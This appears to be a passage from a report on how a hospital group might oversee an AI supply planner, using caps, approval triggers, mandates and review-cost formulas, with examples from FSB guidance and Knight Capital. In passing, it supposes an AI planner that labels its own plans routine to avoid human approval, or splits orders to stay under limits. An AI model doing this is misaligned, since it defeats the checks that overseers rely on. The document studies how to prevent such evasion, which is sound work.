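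Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted errors are also a form of surveillance. If managers use the results to rank or discipline staff, reviewers have a reason to reject anything that resembles a test, which will raise both the catch rate and the number of false blocks. The results are more reliable, and staff are more likely to accept them, if managers use them to decide on breaks, training, better screens or a different check.

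The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may do better in practice than on the test, because a person can notice something odd that no one anticipated. They may also do much worse, if the planted errors are easier to spot than the planner's real ones. The group can bring test results closer to real performance by adding every bad transfer its reviewers miss to the collection, as it appeared on their screens.

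## Deciding which plans count as routine

A hospital group that has measured its reviewers' catch rate knows how much protection a review gives, but it still has to decide which plans need one. People have to decide this in advance for whole categories of plans, because sorting 10,000 plans a month by hand would take nearly as long as approving them. (That figure is invented, like all the others for the hospital group.) The people deciding can ask six questions about each category.

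1. Can people undo the plan, and for how long?
2. How large is the worst loss?
3. Can someone check the result cheaply?
4. Is the case like those the organisation has already seen?
5. Does the plan affect someone's rights or ration something scarce?
6. Do many small plans add up to a large one?

A good answer to one question can sometimes make up for a bad answer to another, except when a plan affects rights or rationing. Those plans should normally need a person's approval, however well they do on the other questions.

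### Putting mistakes right

Reversibility comes first because it largely determines whether an organisation needs to approve a plan beforehand. If people can undo a plan, they can correct a mistake after the planner has acted, and sound plans don't have to wait. But they need enough time to notice the mistake and act on it. Suppose a glove supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, and a buyer checks the planner's orders at nine every weekday morning. She can cancel an order placed on Tuesday afternoon, but one placed on Friday afternoon becomes final on Saturday, and she doesn't see it until Monday. The organisation could safely leave the orders from Monday to Thursday to the planner, but would have to hold Friday's or negotiate a longer cancellation period.

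A plan is also no more reversible than its least reversible step. The van carrying the ten vials can turn round, and the receiving hospital can send them back for some days, but nobody can take back a dose a patient has received. If the drug needs refrigeration, the time for returning them may be shorter, because a pharmacist may reject vials whose temperature nobody recorded on the journey.

The size of the worst loss comes next because many irreversible plans don't matter. Nobody can undo a wasted van trip, but the loss is only the price of the trip. The worst loss depends on the worst plan the planner could make within the category, which may look nothing like the typical one. Glove orders seem harmless at 40 boxes, but if nothing prevents the planner from ordering 40,000, the category has a large worst loss. Its definition therefore has to include a numerical limit, such as "glove orders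 of up to 100 boxes", and something has to enforce that limit, as a spending cap does for money.

An easy check matters because having time to undo a plan only helps if people can tell that the plan was wrong. A porter can count boxes of gloves in a minute. It's much harder to tell whether the transfer of ten vials was right, because that depends on which patients arrive at two hospitals over the following weeks, and stock records don't show when a doctor chose a weaker drug because the shelf was empty. The check also has to use information that doesn't come from the planner. To confirm that 40 boxes arrived, for example, someone has to count them rather than reread the planner's log.

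### Unfamiliar, rationed and repeated plans

All of those answers come from experience with similar plans, so they are reliable only to the extent that the new plan resembles the earlier ones. An organisation can test this fairly concretely by listing the items, suppliers, sites and quantities in the past year's plans and treating anything outside those ranges as new. But somebody has to choose which features to compare. The drug transfer resembles hundreds of earlier transfers in its item code, route, cost and size, and the only difference is that manufacturers can't keep up with demand.

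The planner can also change while the plans stay the same. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published guidance for financial firms in October 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A year of good glove orders is therefore weaker evidence once the supplier has replaced the planner's model or connected the planner to the pharmacy system. Such a change is a good reason to ask all six questions again.

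The question about rights and rationing covers more than the decisions that the law reserves for a person, because most laws on automated decisions would not apply to a transfer based only on stock counts. A simple test for rationing is whether someone else goes without if the plan goes ahead. The answer can change quickly. Hospitals could treat gloves as routine in 2019, but in the spring of 2020 an order for one ward could leave another without any. So the group can't settle this question once for each item. It needs a list of shortages and someone responsible for keeping it current.

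Small plans also need to be considered together, because five transfers of two vials empty a shelf just as one transfer of ten does. If the group sends every transfer of more than three vials to a pharmacist for approval, the planner may start to choose smaller ones because they arrive sooner. Human buyers also split orders to stay under a limit, and auditors know to look for this. The group can address this by applying the limit to the weekly total for each item at each site, as well as to each plan.

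Adding up one organisation's plans may still not be enough to judge whether they are routine. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's June 2026 draft guidance warned that shared models and data could push institutions towards correlated behaviour and amplify herding. Hospitals could have the same problem. If ten hospital groups use the same planner and it orders an extra month of saline for each of them after the same news report, each order is prudent by itself, but together they may cause a shortage. No group could see this in its own records, so it would have to ask the planner's supplier how many other customers use it, and perhaps ask the saline manufacturer how orders are changing.

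The table applies the questions to the plans for the gloves and the vials, and to a third kind of plan, delivering an implant set for a booked operation.

| Question | Gloves, up to 100 boxes | Implant set | Ten vials of a scarce drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to undo it | A day to cancel, longer to return | Until the morning of the operation | Until a patient receives a dose |
| Worst loss | A crowded cupboard | A postponed operation, at about $2,000 | A patient without treatment |
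| Cheap check | Count the boxes | Compare the set with the surgeon's list | None |
| Familiar | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Rights or rationing | Not outside a shortage | Not if sets are easy to get | Yes |
| Adding up | Check the weekly total | Check for repeated delays to one surgeon | Small transfers can empty a shelf |

The gloves count as routine and the vials don't. Whether the implants count depends on what a review costs and how many mistakes it catches.

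### Difficulty is a poor test

How hard a plan is to make is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, though many people would rather delegate the easy plans and keep the difficult ones. A van can visit twelve sites in about 479 million different orders, and no clerk could find the best one by hand. Still, a poor route wastes an hour of driving, and the driver will complain about it the same afternoon. Planning to move ten vials requires only a subtraction, but a mistake there could do more harm.

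Difficulty affects how likely a plan is to be wrong, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could correct it. Difficulty also differs between people and software. Planning software may find a good route in a second but send the van to a ward that every porter knows is closed for repainting, because the only notice is on the door. Staff who choose the routine plans based on which ones they find easy would miss that kind of error.

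Complexity matters when it makes a plan's result hard to check. A plan with sixty linked steps, for example, may need a person's approval because nobody could work out afterwards which step caused a problem.

### Who sorts the plans

The planner should not make the final decision on whether its own plan is routine. Suppose someone has typed an extra zero, so the records show 120 vials at the sister hospital instead of 12. The drug then looks plentiful, and the transfer looks both sensible and routine. The same error has produced a bad plan and let it bypass the human approval that might have stopped it. Over time, developers who tune a planner for quick delivery will also tend to favour versions that avoid the approval queue, and the easiest way for a version to avoid it is to label more plans as routine.

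Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a study of AI agents in supply chains, describe organisations giving agents authority over more than the plan itself. An agent may assess the situation, such as whether a jump in demand is an anomaly, while people check its interpretation. It may plan and carry out restocking within limits that people set. It may also coordinate other decision-makers, which includes managing exceptions. The researchers consider this the stage with the most influence over the whole system. A hospital group that gives its AI planner "exception handling" to save time may therefore have let it choose which plans people see, even if people must still approve every exception.

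It is safer for people to write the categories and for separate software to apply them, using data that the planner can't edit, such as a national shortage list and the previous night's stock count. The planner may still notice something odd that the rules don't cover, so it should be able to send a routine plan to a person for approval. It should not be able to exempt a plan from approval that the rules require.

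Someone also has to check that plans are sorted correctly. In the invented example, 200 of the group's monthly plans move scarce drugs and the other 9,800 count as routine. Suppose a pharmacist reads a random 200 of the 9,800 each month and finds none in the wrong category. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 1.5%, or 147 misplaced plans a month. After six months and 1,200 plans without an error, that limit falls to 0.25%, or about 25 plans a month. The group may find that acceptable, but only if few of the 25 could do serious harm, so it would do better to sample more plans for medicines than for gloves.

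### When individual review pays

For a category such as implants, which raises no question of rights or rationing, the group can compare the downsides of reviewing plans with those of not reviewing them. If *p* is the share of plans that are bad and *H* is the harm a bad plan does, the average harm per plan without review is *p* × *H*.

With review, the group pays *r* for each plan, including the cost of any delay. The reviewer stops a share *c* of the bad plans, so the average harm falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*. She also stops a share *f* of the sound plans by mistake. If each false block costs *D*, these add an average of (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*. Review pays if the total cost with it is lower than the cost without it:

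*p* × *H* > *r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Subtracting the harm that gets past the reviewer from both sides leaves

*p* × *c* × *H* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

This is the earlier condition for prior approval with the false blocks worked out in full, but *D* now stands for the loss from one false block instead of delay.

Suppose that 1% of plans are bad, a review costs $3, the reviewer blocks 2% of sound plans and each false block costs $50. The average cost of reviewing a plan is then $3 plus 0.99 × 0.02 × $50, or $3.99. If the reviewer catches half of the bad plans, review prevents an average of 0.005 × *H* in harm per plan, where *H* is the harm done by a bad plan. Review is therefore worth its cost when *H* is more than about $800. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad plans, *H* must be more than about $2,900. The 13.6% rate comes from Anthropic's test of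 people supervising a coding agent, and is included only to show how much the threshold depends on the catch rate.

Implant deliveries fall between the two thresholds. A bad implant plan costs $2,000 in the example, so a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones saves an average of $10 per plan, more than the $3.99 her review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves only $2.72, so her review isn't worth paying for. The group therefore can't decide whether implant deliveries are routine until it has measured what share of bad plans its own reviewers catch.

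The share of bad plans matters just as much as the catch rate, because the formula multiplies the two. If only one plan in a thousand is bad, the $800 threshold becomes about $8,000. So as a planner improves, the case for reviewing each of its plans gets weaker, even if the reviewers stay equally good. Because of false blocks, even free reviews would do more harm than good for plans where a mistake costs less than about $200.

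If an automatic check would stay in place, *c* should count only the bad plans that the reviewer catches and the software misses. Among Anthropic's testers, these were 6 of 1,053. With that figure and the same costs, individual review would be worth paying for only when a bad plan would do more than about $70,000 of harm. Using the full 13.6% would set the threshold at $2,900 and mean paying for many reviews that add almost nothing.

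### Referring only the doubtful plans

The formula treats every plan in a category as equally likely to be bad, but some are much more likely to be bad than others. Suppose the group's 10,000 plans consist of 9,000 with a 0.1% chance of being bad and 1,000 with a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%. If each bad plan does $800 of harm and reviewers catch half of the bad plans they review, reviewing all 10,000 costs $39,900 and prevents $40,000 of harm, a gain of $100. Reviewing only the 1,000 riskier plans costs about $3,900 and prevents $36,400 of harm, a gain of about $32,500.

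Engineers have studied this choice for decades. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) considers systems that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can refer a case to someone else instead of answering. It shows that the best policy is to refer a case whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed threshold. If a correct answer causes no loss, that threshold is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error. No other policy makes fewer errors for the same number of referrals.

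If asking a person costs about $4 and a bad plan does $800 of harm, Chow's threshold for asking is a 0.5% chance that the plan is bad. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If she catches only half of the bad plans, asking is worth half as much and the threshold rises to 1%, which matches the break-even point in the cost formula.

Chow also found a way to estimate errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% sends another 100 plans to a person. Each of those plans had between a 1% and a 2% chance of being bad, so the planner would have made one or two mistakes if it had kept them. Adding up such steps gives the error rate for the plans the planner keeps.

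A newer method, learning to defer, also accounts for people's mistakes. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained systems to decide when to pass a case to a person by considering that person's likely accuracy and bias. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to train the predictor and the referral rule together, which leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. The system refers a case if the expected harm from its own errors is greater than the expected harm from the person's errors plus the burden of asking her.

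This can reverse the decision reached under Chow's rule. Suppose the planner has a 6% chance of getting the glove forecast wrong for a newly opened ward, and any clerk would have the same chance because nobody has records for that ward. Under Chow's rule, the planner may refer the case because it is unsure, whereas a system that had learned to defer would keep it. If the planner gets a drug interaction wrong 3% of the time and a pharmacist gets it wrong 0.5% of the time, that system would refer the case if reducing the chance of a harmful error by 2.5 percentage points is worth more than the pharmacist's time.

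A group that uses this method needs records of how its staff decided the same kinds of cases, and it stops collecting those records once it stops asking staff to decide. Staff may also judge cases less well as the system refers more of them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, so a referral rule based on a fixed human error rate could overload staff.

Both methods depend on calibrated confidence. A planner is calibrated if, among the plans to which it gives a 2% chance of being bad, about 2% are bad. If it gives 0.1% to plans that are bad 3% of the time, it will carry out plans without approval that it should refer, and the referral records won't show the mistake. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks of the time were often overconfident, but that a simple adjustment on fresh data corrected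 much of the error. However, an adjustment based on last year's plans may not hold for plans that involve a new drug or supplier, which are the cases where a warning is most useful.

For serious harms, the group can't check the calibration. If a bad transfer does $50,000 of harm and asking for approval costs $4, Chow's rule lets the planner make a transfer without asking only if the chance of error is below one in 12,500. Confirming so low a rate takes about 37,500 transfers without an error, by the same rule of thumb that applies to the sorting, and at 200 transfers a month that would take more than 15 years. So a confidence score is useful for picking out extra plans to review within a routine category, but it is a poor reason to exempt a plan from review in a category that failed the six questions.

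### Where expected cost fails

Average costs are misleading when a rare mistake could ruin the organisation. Suppose that one plan in ten million causes a loss of $50 million. The expected harm is $5 per plan, and a reviewer who catches half of such plans saves an average of $2.50 per plan. Review costs $4, so under the formula it isn't worthwhile. But at 120,000 plans a year without review, the group has about an 11% chance of suffering the loss within ten years. If losing $50 million would close its hospitals, the money saved on reviews would not make up for that risk.

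Nobody could know that the figure was one in ten million either. If it were one in a million, review would save $25 per plan and would be well worth doing under the formula. To rule out one in a million, the group would need about three million plans without a disaster, which would take 25 years, so no one can measure the figure in time for the decision that depends on it.

Requiring approval for every plan would do little to prevent a rare $50 million loss, because a clerk who reads 120,000 plans a year, in which the disaster may never appear, will probably miss it when it does. It is better to identify the conditions under which a plan could lose that much, and then either make such plans impossible or put them in a small category of their own, where a reviewer has reason to be careful. This is why one of the six questions is about the worst possible loss, separate from any estimate of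 how likely it is.

The scarce-drug transfer shows a different failure. Suppose the ten vials cost $300 and the van trip $40. If the group counts only money, the most it can lose is a few hundred dollars, which is below the $800 threshold, so the formula leaves the transfer to the planner.

An economist could reasonably object that the group has left out the harm to the patient, and including it is certainly better. Health services already put a price on a year of healthy life when they decide which drugs to buy, and any plausible price would push *H* far above the threshold. But if each hospital has one patient who needs the drug, and both would benefit equally, *H* is the same whichever hospital gets the vials. The group still has to decide who gets treated and who may make that choice. A board could publish a priority rule or require a pharmacist or doctor to decide, but if it does neither,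 the planner's default determines which patient gets the drug.

### Triggers for approval in finance

In final guidance published on 15 October 2026, the FSB advised financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and said more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

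The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls for human oversight that suits the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The Greek news site Infocom reports that the final version keeps these five factors. Reversibility isn't among them, though a firm could sensibly count it under risk. Complexity and explainability both affect how easily someone can check a result. The draft also recommends that firms assess a use when they first consider it and again afterwards, so they would notice if a planner had gained new tools since it was approved.

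Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the draft suggested, as one example of a trigger, requiring approval for financial transactions above certain thresholds. A money threshold works well for payments because the amount is a fair measure of the worst loss and software can read it directly. It would not help with the vials, so the hospital group needs triggers based on other facts, such as a drug on the shortage list, a site left with less than three weeks' stock, a supplier the group has never used, or a weekly total above a set quantity.

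The FSB also removed the draft's suggestion that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the final text instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for how people write triggers. A buyer could act on "ask if a transfer seems unusual", but a planner may not flag the same transfers she would, so its trigger has to name a fact that separate software can check. The comparison with an employee still helps explain why an organisation needs a mandate, but it is less useful for deciding what the mandate should contain.

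The FSB's activities create no legal obligations, and the draft describes its twelve practices as a menu, not an international standard. Firms may apply the practices in proportion to their size and to how critical a use is, so a small lender could legitimately have fewer triggers than a global bank. The draft also lets firms choose their own thresholds, and a firm under pressure to save money could set them so high that the planner rarely needs human approval.

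### What people want to delegate

An organisation might also consider which plans people are willing to hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios of an AI agent doing a task, five in each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from every area, so the researchers could compare each person's views across areas.

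People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional tasks. They favoured more automation if they trusted the agent more, wanted it to take the lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Concerns about privacy varied widely between areas but were not associated with willingness to delegate once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

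Many participants asked, in their own words, for what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. They were happy for the AI to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved, oversaw it or had the final say. A person could meet that condition by approving each plan or by setting the rules, so it doesn't determine which plans should be routine.

These preferences match the answers to the six questions for health tasks but not for communication. Nobody can unsend a badly worded message to a landlord, and it may do lasting damage, whereas a traveller can often cancel a flight for a fee. People may be willing to delegate messages because writing them is tedious, which is a fair reason to want help but doesn't make mistakes easier to fix. The participants had all used AI already, so they may be keener on it than the general public. Each scenario got only about 58 answers, so the comparison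 between areas of life is more reliable than the result for any single task.

The survey asked people about tasks done for them, whereas a hospital's planner makes decisions for staff and patients who didn't choose it. Their wishes still matter. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Some of that gap may come from fear for their jobs, and some from knowledge the experts lack. A pharmacist who wants to keep approving a category of transfers might know that the stock records for one site are always a day late. A manager should ask her why before assuming she is simply reluctant.

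### Measuring autonomy in supply chains

Sorting plans into categories determines what a planner may do, but its behaviour within those categories can change. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. They object that the usual scales of autonomy have only a few fixed levels, rely on the assessor's judgement and can't be used to track a system throughout its life. Their framework instead scores each task by how much the user delegates to the agent, how much the agent consults the user and how much the two collaborate. An organisation can keep calculating the score from development until it retires the system.

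Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which each company in a supply chain orders stock from the next one up. Delays and poor information turn small changes in customer demand into large swings further up the chain. They found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. Higher autonomy helped companies further from the customer and hurt those closer. They conclude that autonomy is separate from capability, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision.

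Wards are at the customer's end of a hospital's supply chain, so the result is a reason to look for losses there. This evidence is weak because the simulation tested whether the score measures what it should, and the beer game leaves out most of what makes medical supplies difficult to manage. The result still suggests that the group's central warehouse should not measure the harm of a bad plan by its own costs alone. If it does, it may classify a plan as cheap and routine when the wards are bearing most of the cost.

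A score of this kind could also show when people should reconsider whether a category is routine. Suppose the planner consulted a pharmacist about 40 of its routine medicine orders in January and 5 in June, while its authority and the mix of medicines stayed the same. It is now working more independently than it was when people decided that those orders were routine. It may have learned the pharmacist's preferences, or a software update may have made it less likely to ask. The group can find out which by having the pharmacist read a sample of the orders it no longer asks about.

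## Setting the limits and enforcing them

Once the hospital group knows which plans are routine, it has to write a mandate for the planner and make sure the mandate's limits hold when the planner makes a bad plan. Enforcing the limits is harder than writing them, because the group has to change the ordering system, the pharmacy system and the planner's logins.

The hospital group should first confirm that it needs a planner. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that a team record why something simpler would not do before it builds an agent. The record must include a measurable advantage and a threshold chosen in advance. For a system that coordinates hospital discharges, the suggested threshold is a cut of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patients' stays. If the group's planner only ordered gloves, it could well fail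 such a test, because ordinary stock-control programs already reorder gloves when stock falls to a set level.

### A one-page mandate

If the agent passes, the team writes what Arora and colleagues call an agentic delegation policy. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination with people and other agents, checks, and later changes. The authority part sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may propose but a person must approve, and those it may never take, whatever instructions it receives. The discharge agent may compare medication lists on its own and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order. So far the policy is only a checklist. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners but have not yet tested it on a working system.

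The mandate below applies the same tiers to the hospital group's planner. All of its figures and dates are invented.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep at least three days' stock of everyday supplies on every ward. This goal grants no powers beyond those listed below. |
| Allowed without approval | Order listed supplies from contracted suppliers, book space on scheduled vans, and cancel its own orders. |
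| Allowed with approval | Deliver implants, if a theatre buyer approves. Transfer a drug that is on the shortage list, or leave a site with less than three weeks' stock of any drug, if a pharmacist approves. |
| Forbidden | Open patients' records, add suppliers, sign or renew contracts, or edit stock counts, the shortage list or its own logs. |
| Caps | Per plan: $2,000 and 100 boxes of gloves. Per day: 500 plans and $100,000, with no more than $50,000 in any 12 hours. Per week: a set quantity of each item at each site. |
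| Escalation | Hand the case to the duty buyer if a price is over 10% above contract, stock data are more than 24 hours old, or three attempts at an order have failed. |
| If nobody answers | The plan waits. The request goes to the duty manager after one hour. After four hours, ward staff order the item by hand. |
| Owner | The head of supply, by name, with a named deputy. Either can suspend the planner at any time. |
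| Changes | The owner may narrow the mandate at once. Only the board may widen it. The planner may not change it, create accounts or pass its authority to another system. |
| End | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the planner gets a new model or new tools. |

Implants stay under approval until the group has measured how many bad plans its reviewers catch.

The limit of three attempts matters because, as Arora and colleagues point out, somebody has to decide whether the agent should keep trying, and leaving that decision out often causes runaway behaviour. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. An agent running on without making progress was among the failures they had met most often, and it also had the least research behind it.

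Waiting for approval is a good default for gloves, because a ward has a few days' stock, but it may be a bad one for a scarce drug. If a patient needs the ten vials tonight, an unread request could harm her as badly as a wrong transfer would harm someone at the other hospital. No default can solve this, because either sending or keeping the vials can leave a patient without treatment. The group has to pay for an on-call pharmacist or accept that its approval rule will sometimes do harm.

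The ban on passing authority to another system matters because many agents split their work among helper agents. A helper takes its instructions from the first agent, so a check that covers only the helper's conversation will treat those instructions as a person's. In Claude Code, Anthropic deals with this by checking the task when the agent hands it over, while it is still clear that no person asked for it. If the hospital group later permits helpers, they should all spend from the planner's own daily cap, because giving each helper a separate cap would raise the total spending limit.

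### Conditions on each action and on the whole plan

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a more exact account of what a mandate does. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it does what the principal asked for
- it rests on evidence the principal accepts
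- it follows a permitted method
- the agent has the authority to take it.

At the edge of the envelope the agent has to ask. Outside it, the agent must escalate the case or leave it alone.

An order for 40 boxes of gloves at the right price and from the right supplier would still fall outside the envelope if the planner based it on last month's stock count. In Armesto and Kolb's own example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and the seat information it uses is less than 15 minutes old. Even then, it may reserve a fare but not buy the ticket.

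Software often can't determine for certain whether an action meets the conditions, because it has to interpret a sentence or rely on a document. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a version based on risk, in which the agent may act if the probability that all the conditions hold is above a threshold, and the threshold is higher for more serious actions. If each of the four conditions has a 98% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 92%. An action with a 95% threshold would then go to a person, even though each condition on its own is more than 95% likely to hold. This method works only if the probabilities are accurate.

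Checking each action separately isn't enough either, because actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. Armesto and Kolb's example is a company that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but never both for the same payment. The hospital's mandate has no such rule. It allows the planner to cancel its own orders and to order from any contracted supplier. Suppose the planner cancels Thursday's glove delivery and reorders from a slightly cheaper supplier that can't deliver until Tuesday. Both steps are permitted, but the ward runs out of gloves over the weekend. The group can prevent this with a rule about the sequence, such as no cancellation until another supplier has confirmed delivery by the original date.

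The clause on changes follows from another of their results. Adding a condition can only shrink the envelope, so the head of supply can safely do it alone at any time. Giving the planner a new tool or role may enlarge the envelope even if every old condition stays in place, so it needs the board's consent, which should be based on evidence from a trial.

Armesto and Kolb also suggest measuring how much an envelope changes when someone rewords the mandate without altering its meaning. The group could try this on a small scale by writing its mandate in five ways, running the same 200 past cases under each, and counting the cases in which the planner's decision about whether to ask changes. Any clause whose rewording causes many changes is too vague to leave to the planner's interpretation. Like the rest of their framework, which they describe as a research agenda, this measure has no record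 of use in a working organisation.

### Why a cap can beat both freedom and refusal

Economists studied such limits long before anyone could apply them to AI. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström considered a principal who delegates to a better-informed agent with slightly different aims, and who can't use payments to influence the agent. She can only limit which choices the agent may make. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991), Melumad and Shibano worked out the best set of permitted choices for some simple cases.

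The glove orders can illustrate one such case. Order sizes run from 0 to 1, where 1 means 100 boxes, and the ideal order is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The planner knows the ideal but always aims 0.1 too high, perhaps because its developers penalised shortages more than waste. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and ideal orders, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

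If the planner is free to choose, every order is 0.1 too high and the loss is always 0.1², or 0.0100. If the principal refuses to delegate and knows nothing about the ward's needs, her best choice is always to order 0.5, and her expected loss is 0.0833. Now suppose she delegates with a cap, *c*. The planner orders 0.1 too much whenever the ideal is below *c* − 0.1, and orders exactly *c* when the ideal is higher. The expected loss is

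0.1² × (*c* − 0.1) + ((1 − *c*)³ + 0.1³) / 3

This is lowest when 1 − *c* equals 0.1, which makes the best cap 0.9.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No delegation, always order 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| Delegation with no cap | 0.0100 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.8 | 0.0100 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.7 | 0.0153 |

The cap of 0.9 changes nothing when the ward needs fewer than 80 boxes. When the ward needs 85, the planner orders 90 instead of 95, which halves the error. When it needs 100, the cap leaves it 10 short instead of 10 over, which is equally bad in this model. So the cap helps in some cases and never makes the error larger. A cap of 0.8 does as much harm as good, and anything tighter is worse than no cap.

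Most of the gain comes from delegating to someone who knows what the ward needs. The cap cuts the remaining loss by about 13% at most, though it matters more when the planner's aim is further off. If the planner aims 0.3 too high, letting it choose freely gives a loss of 0.0900, which is worse than not delegating. A cap of 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.0540, which makes the planner worth using. If it aims 0.5 too high, the best cap is 0.5 and the planner's knowledge doesn't help the principal.

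The model assumes that the planner knows the right answer, that the principal knows the size and direction of the planner's error, and that this error never changes. The planner chooses only one number, and ordering too many gloves is as bad as ordering too few. On a real ward a shortage is usually worse than a surplus, which is a reason for a looser cap. A real planner also makes other choices, so if the group caps the number of boxes, the planner may still overspend by choosing a more expensive brand. The group should take the qualitative result from this theory, that a moderate cap on the side where the planner errs can improve on both extremes, and use its own records to set the number.

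Caps also guard against mistakes, a use that the model leaves out. The planner in the model knows the right answer, but a real one might order 40,000 boxes because of a typing error.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it

A daily cap also lets the group work out the most it could spend on bad plans before anyone intervenes:

loss ceiling = daily cap × (days to notice + days to stop)

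If a hypothetical cap is $100,000 a day, and the group takes two days to notice a flaw and half a day to stop the planner, the planner could spend up to $250,000 in that time. Noticing the flaw in half a day would reduce that maximum to $100,000 under the same cap. Better monitoring and a lower cap are therefore partly interchangeable, and a group whose wards often need large orders may prefer to pay for monitoring.

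The formula underestimates the possible spending if the daily cap resets at midnight. A flaw that begins at 11 p.m. on Monday and lasts two and a half days ends at 11 a.m. on Thursday. That period includes parts of four calendar days, so the planner could spend up to $400,000. The mandate therefore also limits spending to $50,000 in any 12 hours. Two and a half days contain five 12-hour periods, which brings the maximum back to $250,000.

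A cap on each plan would not be enough. With limits of $2,000 a plan and 500 plans a day, the planner could still spend $1 million a day. The ceiling on total spending also depends on the longest time the group might take to notice a problem, which includes a holiday weekend if nobody looks at the orders then.

Even a correct ceiling covers only what the planner spends. Several harms don't appear in it:

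- A patient goes without a drug after a transfer that cost only a van trip.
- The planner fails to order something. Doing nothing costs nothing, so it never reaches a spending limit.
- A contract costs $500 today but commits the group for five years.
- Private information leaks.
- The smallest hospital always gets its deliveries last.

The group can limit some of these in other units, such as a minimum stock at each site, a maximum contract length or a maximum number of vials per week. It can forbid others, as the mandate does with contracts and patients' records. Someone has to review the results to find unfair patterns and missing orders, because no single plan breaks a limit in those cases.

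### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, had a limit that could have reduced its losses from a well-known software failure, but nothing enforced the limit. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to the servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A software change after 2003 had disabled the check that stopped the function once an order was complete, so when new orders triggered it on 1 August, it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

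The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing another $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning. At the average rate they grew, these positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began. Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

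Knight stopped the orders in 45 minutes, compared with two and a half days for the hospital group, but still lost about $10 million a minute because nothing capped the rate of losses. Its software was a conventional program. An AI planner can go wrong in more ways, but it would need the same cap.

The US market access rule, 15c3-5, already required such a limit. It dates from 2010, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains the text from the year before the accident. A broker's controls had to be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that looked like duplicates. The broker had to keep these financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

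Knight's reviews did not find the gap. The SEC (2013) said the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, when it should have considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case brought under the rule.

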